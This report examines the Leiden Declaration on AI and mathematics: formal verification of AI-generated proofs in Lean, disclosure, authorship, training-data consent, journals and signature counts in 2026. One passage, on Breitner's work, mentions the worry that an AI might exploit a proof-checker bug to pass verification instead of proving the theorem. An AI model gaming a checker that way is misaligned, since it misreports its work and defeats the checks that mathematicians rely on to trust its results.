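Gowers worried less about unreliable proofs by July partly because he had just used Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without knowing any Lean. By November this had become more common. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) contains instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. This makes errors easier to catch, but the need for a subscription raises the working group's concern about access.

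The biggest test so far of AI's reliability came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code. By mid-November, authors had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This retraction rate was very low, but nobody had yet systematically checked many of the other papers.

Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main result. The working group had warned about such gaps between formal and human versions of mathematics.

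Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how powerful AI models found a series of bugs in its kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency, written by Claude under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that runs it, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language.

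These checkers were ready when, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code written with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the following day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

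No earlier AI proof of a famous conjecture had addressed the working group's first concern so thoroughly. But the Riemann hypothesis was a convenient case, because Mathlib already had everything needed to state it. The company Axiom has formalized a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and in November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for one important family of groups. For results like this, the weak point is still whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

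Mathematicians can have a reliable proof without understanding why it works. Alpöge released the code without a paper to explain it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Hadari and Koberda note that when the proof was certified, mathematicians could say why they accepted the theorem but still had to explain why the argument works. They also describe mathematicians organising seminars and writing explanations in response to OpenAI's papers. This response is some evidence against Gowers's darkest scenario, at least while there are still experts who want to understand the results.

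Attribution also remains contentious. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, since it came with a Lean proof, although the version for human readers is mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians were still angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and whose ideas it had used. Avigad and colleagues contrast this case with the unit distance result, which they praise for contributing to understanding.

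Access has become harder in one respect, because formal proofs can be enormous. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could check the 13 million lines only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The working group had written that no proprietary equipment should be necessary to understand a proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can check a proof like this, but few mathematicians have such a machine of their own.

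The evidence on autonomy is mixed. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze and Terence Tao, signed a separate declaration arguing that testing AI systems on mathematical problems does not serve the field's needs. But mathematicians also help decide what the benchmarks contain. For one benchmark, according to Epoch AI, Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them. This fits Gowers's view that companies will follow mathematicians' judgement of what is interesting, at least as long as they need that judgement to make their results impressive.

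## What the text asks of mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies

The working group responds to these threats with its 23 recommendations and an unnumbered section on commercial AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* arranges the recommendations by audience, so the same subject can come up more than once. They are easier to compare by purpose:

| Purpose | Individual mathematicians | Organisations and funders | Policymakers |
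|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Disclose tools; make reviewing easier; follow open science | Lead on rules for publishing and reviewing | – |
| Correctness | Keep responsibility for correctness | Maintain standards of rigour; insist on peer-reviewed outlets | – |
| Credit and rights | Affirm human authorship; attribute ideas properly | Protect authors' rights | Protect authors' rights |
| Knowledge and debate | Join public debate; stay informed; welcome newcomers | Build expertise and plan ahead | Consult experts and ignore hype |
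| Independence and ethics | Choose tools carefully; consider the consequences of research | Support public laboratories; help researchers who work with companies; align funding with values | Regulate the AI industry; invest in public computing |

A mathematician can follow most of the recommendations for individuals without anyone's permission. The others mostly need money or new rules.

### Disclosing tools and computing

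The working group wants papers to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It would cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models, so someone who used a program to multiply large polynomials would have to mention it even if they had never used AI. Reviewers should follow the publisher's rules and, if these allow AI, say how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

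Disclosure helps readers know where to look for mistakes. If a model wrote the survey of earlier work, for example, a referee knows to check the references. The group expects the section's form to change, and it does not explain which computing resources authors should report.

Some papers that cite the Declaration already contain disclosures about AI use, but these differ a lot. Hadari and Koberda name ChatGPT, list what they used it for, including searching the literature and developing ideas, and accept responsibility for the text. The whole statement in *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) is "All text and arguments are the authors' own." In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao reports using AI for literature search, diagrams, completing text and turning slides into an article, but does not name a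 tool. None of the three disclosures gives a model's version or the amount of computing used. These details hardly matter in reflections on mathematics, but they would matter in a paper whose main theorem a model had proved.

*Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study by mathematicians who used language models, reports that hundreds of papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their preprints, now disclose AI use. It also says that following the Declaration's principles improved the mathematicians' understanding of their subject and deepened their scientific relationships with colleagues. Nobody knows how many other authors used AI without disclosing it. For Tao, the scenario to avoid "at all costs" is that authors use AI secretly because they fear criticism from their peers. The recommendation to disclose therefore depends on how colleagues react, because some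 authors will hide their AI use if referees treat disclosure as an admission of cheating.

Axel Boldt, of Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, argues in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) that mathematicians need stricter rules. Boldt wants authors to publish the exact version of the model, the prompts and the harness, which is software that guides a model by giving it further prompts, data or tools. Boldt warns that prompting could otherwise become a secret art, as alchemy was.

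OpenAI has varied in how much it discloses about its own results. For the unit distance result, it revealed neither the prompt nor the exact model. In July 2026 it published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if no single broken connection can split a network in two, you can choose closed loops in it that together use every connection exactly twice. This time OpenAI released the full two-page prompt, which told several AI agents to try different approaches in parallel and others to look for mistakes. Other mathematicians can copy that technique, but OpenAI again did not give the model's version. In both cases it said that a model had found the proof, so it arguably did what the working group asks. This supports Boldt's view that the request is too weak.

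But complete records are not always practical. OpenAI could publish one prompt because it started one automated run. A mathematician who has talked to a chatbot for three months may have hundreds of pages of conversation, much of it about ideas that failed, and few referees would read it. Some authors who use AI might also think it unfair to face demands that other mathematicians do not. Boldt replies that they did much less work and should accept a higher burden of proof.

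### Responsibility for correctness

The Leiden Declaration states that when authors use automated techniques, responsibility for the correctness of the arguments, results and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". It also asks organisations to hold automated results to standards that address their particular risks. These standards might include a human description of the central arguments, formal verification, cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission.

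The request for human descriptions addresses a known weakness in how AI systems explain proofs. In June 2026 the First Proof project published a test of four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. The systems produced at least one acceptable solution for seven of the problems. But according to Boldt, several referees noticed that the systems explained routine steps in exhausting detail and glossed over the new ones. Boldt suspects this is because routine steps appear much more often in the training data.

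Tao adds that AI can polish a proof too much. People who write up a difficult step often leave traces of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it as a community, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He wants mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about explaining and refereeing.

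Tao calls the Declaration an "excellent starting point" and adds a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

Tao's standard is stricter than the Declaration, which includes a human description as only one of several things that organisations might require. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November, because nobody had yet explained the argument. Bryna Kra, one of the drafters, told the Rényi Institute that a proof is not truly interesting if people cannot understand and explain it. Her view is milder than Tao's, since an uninteresting proof can still be complete. The two views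 are not entirely independent, because Tao thanks Kra for comments on an early version of the lecture.

### Credit and human authorship

Because language models often fail to cite the work they use, the working group asks authors to actively look for it, and to say in the paper when they cannot attribute a result satisfactorily. Readers will then not mistake a missing reference for a claim to originality.

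A more controversial recommendation is to "affirm the humanity of authorship". The group writes that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Leiden University summarises this as treating AI as a tool rather than an author.

Gowers is not sure what the recommendation means. Nobody has credited the unit distance solution itself to a human, and he thinks nobody should. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, cited the same passage as one reason he did not endorse the Declaration. OpenAI has also objected that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

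Michael Harris, one of the drafters, reports Hales's view and answers both mathematicians in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on Silicon Reckoner. In Harris's view, authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to decide politically who qualifies. Particle physicists did this in 1988, when the collaboration behind the Stanford Linear Detector decided to list all its physicists as authors of its physics papers, and its engineers as well on the first one.

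Harris argues that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. Harris makes a similar argument about responsibility. After gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank in Bhopal, nobody suggested that the tank was responsible for the deaths and injuries, although courts spent decades deciding who was.

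Harris overstates the disagreement, however, by writing that Gowers wants AI to be eligible for authorship. Gowers says only that no human should get credit for the solution, and his comparison of theorems with unnamed stars suggests that some results might have no author.

Part of the dispute arises because the working group treats credit and responsibility together. The nine mathematicians who explained the unit distance proof can vouch for it without having discovered it. The people whose papers the model used deserve some credit too, which may be what the group means by the "collective human labor behind a result". If a paper with human authors states clearly that a model found the proof, it need not mislead anyone, as OpenAI fears it would. The working group says the model itself should not get credit, and according to Harris most journals currently seem to accept only human authors.

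### An example: a lemma from a language model

Suppose a number theorist writing a paper needs a lemma, a small result used in a longer proof. The lemma is that if a prime *p* divides *a*² − *b*², where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers, then *p* divides *a* − *b* or *a* + *b*. The author asks a language model for a proof. The model factors *a*² − *b*² as (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) and uses the fact that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. It then writes the proof in Lean, and Lean accepts it. Most lemmas in research papers are harder, but the author's obligations are the same.

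The author should disclose both the language model and Lean, and explain what each did. Reporting the amount of computing is harder, because a chatbot subscriber does not know how much a reply took. The number of attempts and the approximate cost would be a reasonable substitute.

The author then has to verify that Lean checked the right statement. For natural numbers, subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the model stated the lemma for natural numbers, *a* − *b* would be 0 whenever *a* was smaller than *b*. Every prime divides 0, so the lemma would hold trivially in those cases, and the proof would show nothing about the actual difference between the two numbers. Stating the lemma for integers, which can be negative, avoids this problem. The author should also read the ordinary proof, to take responsibility for it and to make sure it explains the important step.

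Finally, the author has to give credit. The fact about primes is in Euclid's *Elements*, so a textbook reference would be enough. For a lemma from current research, the author would need to look for papers the model might have drawn on, and perhaps ask a specialist. The author can write that the model found the proof, but should not list it as a co-author.

An invented disclosure for this case might read:

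> A language model (name and version) found the proof of Lemma 3 and translated it into Lean. This took four attempts and cost about $5. We checked and rewrote the proof, and confirmed that the Lean statement, which uses integers, matches the lemma. The Lean code is in the supplement. We looked for earlier versions of the argument and cite a textbook that contains it.

Boldt would also want the prompts and would require the Lean proof. Tao would want to know whether the author could explain the lemma in a talk, which is easy here. In a real paper, the search for earlier work would probably take the longest, and Lean cannot help with it.

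### Consent for training data

The working group asks mathematical societies to develop sample licensing agreements that protect authors. It says that nobody should use material as training data "without consent", and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. It does not explain how these two different standards fit together. If a publisher needs consent, it can license a paper for AI training only after the author agrees. With an opt-out, it can go ahead unless the author objects, so authors who don't read their contracts lose the protection.

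Gowers thinks this recommendation fits a time when mathematics spread mainly through journals. Almost all new work now appears on arXiv first, and he says one can hardly ask companies not to train on it once it is on the internet. He also asks what right an author loses, arguing that mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their papers and so need a reason to object when a machine does.

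He is right that a publishing agreement does little to protect a paper that anyone can already download. But posting a paper online does not automatically permit every use of it. The working group also asks governments to strengthen authors' legal protections, and a new law could cover preprints. However, that recommendation is only one sentence long and gives no detail on what the law should require.

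Gowers mentions two reasons someone might object. They might worry about what language models will do to mathematical practice, or fear that the models' mathematical ability will carry over to much more dangerous reasoning. The working group raises both worries elsewhere in the Declaration but does not use them to argue for consent. It has another argument in the attribution problem, because a mathematician who learns an idea from a paper is supposed to cite it.

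### Peer-reviewed journals

The working group wants organisations to demand that mathematicians keep publishing their results in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It accepts that blog posts and press releases can help, but says they "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny".

Gowers does not support this. He dislikes the current publication system and would see it as a benefit if a flood of AI-generated papers made it unsustainable. He does not want a free-for-all, but he expects that preserving mathematical traditions will take something more innovative than journals. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, similarly complains that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The recommendation on journals is an example, because mathematicians value having experts check results, and journals are one customary way of arranging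 that.

Tao has more sympathy for the system. Referees volunteer their work and get little credit, but he thinks they are essential for turning individual achievements into shared understanding. He does not believe journals can do without them. He suggests that AI could filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attributions or incoherent explanations, much as journals already screen for plagiarism.

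A filter would not solve the whole problem, because Tao expects even correct, well-written AI proofs to overwhelm the volunteers. With two referees each, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would need more than 1,400 reports. Tao also lists newer projects, including a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks and a registry of formalized proofs. The video journal fits the recommendation, which does not require a traditional publisher. A registry might help people find correct proofs, but it would not meet the recommendation unless people also reviewed its contents.

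### Public laboratories, regulation and companies

The working group asks organisations and funders to support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are administratively and financially independent from industry. It asks governments for public computing infrastructure, from basic services for online collaboration to computer clusters. This would help people like Kevin Buzzard, who had to borrow a machine from Anthropic to check the company's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

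The group does not estimate the cost of any of these measures. Public laboratories would struggle to match the largest companies' computing power, but they could test commercial systems independently and develop smaller ones. The group also recommends supporting technologies that need fewer resources and that individual researchers can use.

Mathematicians who work with companies are often at a disadvantage in negotiations, since the company has lawyers and they may not. The Declaration therefore asks mathematical organisations to provide legal representation and to help develop codes of professional practice. It also asks funders to consider whether a joint project with industry fits the Declaration's values.

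The declaration calls for "significantly increased public oversight" of the AI industry. Among its reasons why this is in the public interest are military and surveillance programmes, misinformation and environmental impact. It does not propose a law or regulator, so a government that agreed would still have to decide how to provide that oversight. Its advice to consult experts, including mathematicians, before believing press releases is much easier to follow.

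The section on commercial AI mostly explains how companies use mathematics. It ends with two requests about collaborations between mathematicians and industry. These collaborations should meet the standards that the working group expects of other mathematicians, and they must respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about corporate policies. The requests do not apply to results that a company produces by itself, unless its own mathematicians count as collaborators.

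### Cautious and firm wording

The Declaration often qualifies its advice to mathematicians on how to do their research. It requests formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate" and asks mathematicians to stay informed about new tools "as appropriate to your interests and research". It also asks them to consider which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all", and whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be enough. If not, they should consider whether upholding the Declaration's values is worth a delay in getting results.

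The phrase about formal proofs probably reflects disagreement within the group. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris calls the formalization of research mathematics "stultifying and a waste of time" in almost all cases. He considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles. Harris and Sander Dahmen, one of the group's formalization specialists, would probably not have agreed on a stronger request.

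This is an interpretation, because no drafter has said that the group chose these phrases to bridge such differences, and Kra rejects the word "compromise". The conditions also make practical sense. Some lemmas take minutes to formalize, while others depend on definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean, so a uniform requirement in May 2026 would have been unreasonable. It may also have been sensible not to ask for too much. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which endorsed the text but did not write it, calls the recommendations "intentionally modest" in a statement on the declaration's website.

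The Declaration is firmer about regulation, which it demands unconditionally. It also tells mathematicians to enter into outside partnerships "only" if these respect its values. But it leaves each mathematician to judge which partnerships do so, and to evaluate the ethical consequences of their own research "to the best of your abilities". Jarod Alper, the author with a position at Google DeepMind, presumably does not think the limit on partnerships rules out working with an AI company.

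The drafters may have used the firmer language because they found it easier to agree on what governments should do than on how their colleagues should prove theorems. Scientific American reported that they all shared some basic concerns. If those included worries about the AI industry, the group would have had less reason to soften that part.

### What became of the organisers' proposals

In their March article, Commelin and colleagues suggested that a statement of ethical principles might cover attribution, disclosure, licences and a code of conduct for using AI. The Declaration includes all four in some form. It also includes their call for academic infrastructure, and the working group added that public and not-for-profit funders should pay for it. The Declaration takes up their concern about energy use by asking mathematicians to consider energy-efficient tools.

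Other ideas disappeared or became much weaker. The organisers wanted universities to review their curricula, but the Declaration mentions education only in the preamble. They also wanted benchmarks that belong to the mathematical community, but the Declaration does not mention these. They had suggested disclosing both training data and computing resources, but the Declaration asks authors to disclose their tools and computing without asking companies to disclose their training data. This makes attribution harder, because an author who does not know what a model was trained on can only guess which papers its output draws on.

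The working group added the recommendations on regulation, journals and withdrawing from harmful research. These additions make the Declaration more political than the organisers' proposal. Gowers could not support some of the Declaration's recommendations, including the one on journals.

The organisers had imagined a "living" statement that professional societies would ideally maintain. The working group leaves it to professional organisations to add their own provisions, but does not make anyone responsible for updating the common text. The version that appeared on arXiv in September 2026 still describes AI as it was in May. Because societies can add their own provisions, their rules may differ. This would let them suit the rules to their fields, but would be less convenient for authors who publish in several countries.

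The panel series in the Fields Institute's *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration* ran from September to November 2026 and took up recommendations for individuals, according to the Leiden Declaration website. It treated each recommendation as an open problem in practice, because they are "written at the level of principle" and leave mathematicians to work out what they mean for referee reports, co-authored papers and classrooms. Ursula Martin, one of the drafters, was a panellist for the session on reviewing.

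### What adoption would add

The working group cannot enforce any of this. The Declaration has no complaints procedure or penalties, though a signatory who hides the use of a language model might lose the respect of colleagues who find out.

Journals could do more, since an editor can return a paper that has no disclosure section and can correct or retract one whose authors gave false information. Kra told the Rényi Institute that publishers currently disagree about which uses of AI authors should disclose and how. She wants mathematicians to agree on what they consider acceptable and to tell the publishers. A common disclosure form would save authors work and make papers easier to compare. It would be most effective if journals punished concealment but not the use of AI itself, since otherwise authors would have an incentive to hide their use of AI, which is what Tao worries about.

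Professional societies usually have less direct power over research, but they can write model contracts and codes of conduct, and many publish their own journals. Funders can attach conditions to grants, as the US National Institutes of Health did after Asilomar. For example, a funder could require researchers to share their Lean code or report how much computing they used. It could also pay for the computing, so that these rules would not favour people at wealthy universities.

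Companies that fund their own mathematics and announce the results on their own websites can avoid most of these rules. They would have to comply if they wanted to publish in a journal or work with researchers on public grants. Otherwise, binding rules would have to come from governments.

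## The signatures and what the counts show

### Publication day

Leiden University published its announcement of the Declaration at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 June 2026. Everyone else had to wait until noon, according to Harris's post on Silicon Reckoner, which reproduced the drafters' press release. The New York Times, *Science* and Scientific American all ran articles the same day, so their reporters must have known about the text in advance. Scientific American wrote that the IMU "plans to endorse" it, although the endorsement came out that day too.

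Much of the New York Times article is a conversation by video and email with Harris, Martin and Ochigame. In the extracts posted on the blog New Savanna (2026), the three stress different things. Harris wanted to "recover control of the narrative" about mathematics from the AI industry. Martin thought OpenAI had got lucky with the unit distance conjecture, but called what the technology can achieve "absolutely extraordinary" and said the authors were challenging only the framing and behaviour around it. Ochigame complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. This was slightly overstated, since OpenAI had published abridged reasoning.

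The drafters had also gathered statements from well-known people outside the working group. Besides Scholze and Goldberg, the press release quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad. Strogatz wrote that AI could become a powerful partner in discovery, and described the Declaration as a call for mathematicians to protect "proof, attribution, and the quest for insight". Buzzard said mathematicians should find it striking that technology companies are suddenly interested in their work. Avigad considered the text a helpful framework for deciding "how, when, and whether" to use the new tools. Buzzard and Avigad are two of the best-known advocates of proof assistants, so their support made it harder to dismiss the Declaration as hostile to computers.

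Terence Tao helped spread the news, announcing online that the "long-awaited" text was "now live and seeking signatories". Harris had mixed feelings about Tao's prominence. The week before, OpenAI had published a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research, and Harris told AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep turning to one person as the voice of mathematics, as The Star reported. But Tao's prominence brought the Declaration at least one signature, from Víctor Tercero of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, who discovered it after a lecture by Tao.

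### A milder press release

Harris described Leiden University's version of the press release as "slightly adapted". Most of the text is the same, but several of the changes make it milder. The drafters begin by asking what happens if a proof is the work of "a proprietary AI model that academic researchers cannot access". Leiden University changed this to "an algorithm that no one fully understands". This shifts the question from a company's decision to keep its model closed, which the company could reverse or a government could forbid, to a property of the technology for which nobody in particular is to blame.

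The drafters end by warning that without clear choices AI "places the foundations of science under severe pressure". In the university's version, AI "may" place them "under pressure". The university also left out the advice to withdraw from harmful work and the paragraph on warfare and mass surveillance. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, had called the larger part of current developments "a total mess where science itself is under attack". The university replaced her comment with a calmer statement from the IMU's vice president. It kept Scholze's praise but cut his remark that he generally avoids reading text written by AI.

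The university weakened only some of the message. It kept the demand that governments regulate the AI industry, and added that researchers should disclose their prompts, which the Declaration does not ask for. Neither Harris nor the university explains who wanted the changes. The changes probably had little direct effect on the signatures, because people sign on a website that has the full text, but some readers will have decided whether to visit it based on one version or the other.

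### How people sign

Any individual who agrees with the Declaration can sign it on its website, but organisations, departments and institutions cannot. Affiliations serve only to identify signatories. The website displays statements from institutions and quoted individuals separately, and these do not count as signatures.

The arXiv version of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* mentions only ORCID as a way to confirm one's identity, but people can also use an email address. Of 200 entries on two pages of the list from November 2026, 147 have an ORCID mark, 38 are marked "verified email", and 15 have neither. The administrators do not explain what a missing mark means. The entry for Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist, has no mark.

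These checks make it harder to sign in someone else's name, but they do not confirm that a signatory is a mathematician. Anyone can get an ORCID identifier for free, and an email check only shows that the person can read mail at that address. The administrators also depend on visitors to notice false entries and report impersonation through a form on the website.

They have not always enforced the rule about individuals. A Romanian association, Asociatia Grupul Verde, appears on the list between two mathematicians. Jan van Neerven, the president of the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, signed as an individual but used the comment field to announce the society's endorsement. The website counts his entry as one signature. A few such entries make no real difference to a total in the thousands.

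### Thirty-seven, 130 or 150

For the first day, The Next Web reported 37 verified signatories, Gizmodo more than 130 "by the time of publication", and AFP more than 150.

The simplest explanation is that the reporters looked at the website at different times. The Declaration had about 1,500 signatures six days later, an average of 250 a day, so the total could easily have risen from 37 to 150 within a few hours. The word "verified" also suggests that The Next Web may have counted only people whose identity the website had already confirmed. None of the three outlets gives a time of day, so it is impossible to choose between these explanations, and both may be partly right.

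It is also unclear whether anyone signed before publication. Gizmodo's phrase could refer to the publication of the Declaration or of its own article later that day. If it refers to the article, it is not evidence of early signatures. Tao's announcement that the text was now seeking signatories suggests that signing opened to the public on 2 June. The drafters obviously collected the quotations for the press release beforehand, and they may also have invited some people to sign a little early, such as those who had commented on the draft, but no source reports that they did.

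AFP described the 150 supporters it reported as professors "from across the world", but some probably weren't. The signing form was never limited to professors, and other outlets, such as Moneycontrol in India, used the same figure for "mathematicians". AFP's own article begins with "dozens of mathematicians". Most of the 150 could have been professors, since the first people to hear about the Declaration may have been more senior than those who signed later. But it would be surprising if no students or postdoctoral researchers had signed.

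### From 1,500 to 4,445

| Date in 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 2 June | 37 to more than 150 |
| 8 June | More than 1,500 |
| 11 June | More than 2,100 |
| 19 June | 2,616 |
| August | More than 3,000 |
| 12 November | 4,440 |
| 13 November | 4,443 |
| 24 November | 4,445 |

The figure for 8 June comes from Cursor, the Eindhoven university newspaper, and Ganapathy used the same round number when asking colleagues to sign. Harris reported the 2,100 in the column for Columbia. The exact figures come from copies of the website that web archives or search engines stored on those dates.

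Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) gives a total of more than 2,300 signatures in June. That figure was probably a few days old when the article came out, because it mentions a *Nature* editorial published on 18 June, and the website listed 2,616 people by 19 June.

The figure of 4,440 must be later than the June date that search results sometimes give it, if the total was 2,616 on 19 June. Tercero's comment, on one of the pages showing 4,440, also suggests a later date. It mentions a lecture that was probably Tao's public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July, where Tao presented the Declaration. The search results probably give the date when the page first appeared, while the number on it has changed since.

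Almost 60% of the signatures came in the first 17 days, about 150 a day. The average then fell to about 12 a day until mid-November. Between 12 and 24 November, the list grew by only five names. That is a net figure, because the administrators can remove entries.

The list had only two more names on 24 November than on 13 November, even though the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, was probably the year's biggest news about AI and mathematics. Most people who knew about the Declaration and wanted to sign it had probably done so by then. They could also sign the joint declaration by 25 Fields medallists, which Tao (2026) announced on 11 September.

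### Who the signatories are

The website does not publish totals by country or career stage. The two pages with 200 names give some idea, although they are not a random sample and signatories describe themselves in different ways:

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Professors of any rank, including retired ones | 49 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 16 |
| Students, mostly doctoral | 16 |
| Other positions | 17 |
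| No position given | 102 |

Many of those who give no position are certainly professors. Geordie Williamson, for instance, a well-known mathematician in Sydney, lists only the university. The true share of professors is therefore higher than a quarter, but many signatories clearly are not professors. About a third of those who give a position are students or postdoctoral researchers, a much larger share than among the authors. The working group thinks AI will affect students and postdocs most.

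Of the 200, 153 give an affiliation in Europe, the United States or Canada. Thirty-eight are at institutions in 19 other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Australia, Japan, Niger and Pakistan, and the other nine give no clear location. Only four of the 200 are at African institutions, four are in China (including Hong Kong), and three are in India and Pakistan together.

Harris wrote that 2,100 "mathematicians" had signed. Most signatories probably are mathematicians, but the list also includes a data scientist at a shipping company, a retired dean of information technology and a scholar of economics and political science. Their signatures are welcome, since the working group also addresses other fields and professions.

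### Signed or only quoted

Several of the best-known supporters may not be on the list. The Next Web described the Declaration as "signed by" Peter Scholze in its summary, but the article mentions only an endorsement with a personal statement. Harris also wrote that Scholze and Tao had "endorsed" the text. Public support from Strogatz, Buzzard, Avigad, Goldberg and Robbert Dijkgraaf consists of quotations, which do not establish whether they also signed.

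Other prominent people did sign, including Aaronson and David Ben-Zvi, both at the University of Texas at Austin, and Williamson. The signatories also include someone from the industry, Grant Passmore of Imandra, which develops automated reasoning software.

A quotation from Scholze probably matters more to the public than his name among 4,445 others. It is also more informative, because he explains what he supports and why.

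### Different reasons for signing

Signatories can leave a comment, and 23 of the 200 did. Some comments are very short, such as that of Cristian Calude of the University of Auckland, who signed "because I love mathematics". Others show that people with quite different views of AI signed the declaration.

Tom Brown of Simon Fraser University quoted a comparison of language models to strip mining and expected governments to use AI for surveillance and warfare. Troy Astarte of Swansea University had written a union motion on resisting AI. By contrast, Guihui Zou of Guangzhou University thought mathematicians would inevitably collaborate with AI, and signed because humans should still understand the mathematics and take responsibility for papers. Likun Xie of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics thought AI could help, but wanted authors to disclose when it suggests a proof idea or a connection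 between papers, since finding these would otherwise take real intellectual effort.

Some signatories raised concerns that the Declaration covers only briefly. Manan Jain, at the Indian research institute IISER Mohali, warned that profit-driven AI could widen the gap between the global south and the rest of the mathematical world. Abdel-Hameed Nawar of Cairo University wanted economists and political scientists to adopt similar standards, because AI can also produce statistical analyses that look authoritative but misinterpret the data.

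Signatories did not have to agree with every sentence, and some listed their objections. Delio Mugnolo of the University of Hagen questioned the emphasis on merit and argued that mathematical results need not be peer reviewed as long as they could be at any time. Hans-Christoph Grunau of Magdeburg, by contrast, signed believing that peer-reviewed journals will matter more than ever. Both count equally towards the total, although they disagree about one of the main recommendations for organisations.

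Williamson supported several points without reservation but thought it "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors. Thomas Hales, who objected to the same recommendation, did not endorse the Declaration, and Gowers did not sign it. People evidently differ in how much they can disagree with the Declaration and still sign it, so a signature is a poor guide to someone's opinion of any particular recommendation.

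Others found the text too cautious. Constantin Meili, a doctoral student in Genoa, signed "wholeheartedly" but wanted more protection for the spiritual and artistic beauty of mathematics. He called the Declaration a first step.

### How much support this is

Harris called the way mathematicians had rallied behind the Declaration's values "unprecedented". Few statements about research practice attract thousands of signatures in under three weeks, but mathematicians have helped to start larger campaigns. In 2012 a blog post by Gowers led to a boycott of the publisher Elsevier, and the boycott gathered more than 10,000 signatures within a year. The numbers are not directly comparable because researchers from all fields could join the boycott, but signing it also committed them to something more specific, such as not publishing in Elsevier's journals or not refereeing for them.

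Signing the Declaration takes a few minutes and creates no enforceable obligation. But signers take a public position, which may be uncomfortable for those who work with an AI company or hope to. The total is therefore good evidence that the text reached people in many countries and that thousands of them were willing to support it openly.

The signature count is much weaker evidence of what mathematicians in general think. The world has at least tens of thousands of research mathematicians, so most have not signed. Some disagree, some have never heard of the Declaration, and some do not sign public statements on principle. The website offers no way to register opposition, and its most likely visitors already care about the subject or have colleagues who do. Only a survey of randomly chosen mathematicians could show how widely they share the working group's views.

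## What institutions endorsed and where they held back

### The International Mathematical Union

Institutions cannot sign the Declaration, so those that support it publish statements instead. The IMU published its endorsement on the day the text came out. Sorger (2026) announced it in a short circular, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, addressed to the adhering organisations through which countries belong to the IMU. He wrote that the Executive Committee and the Committee on Publishing, which Ilka Agricola chairs, had followed the drafting closely.

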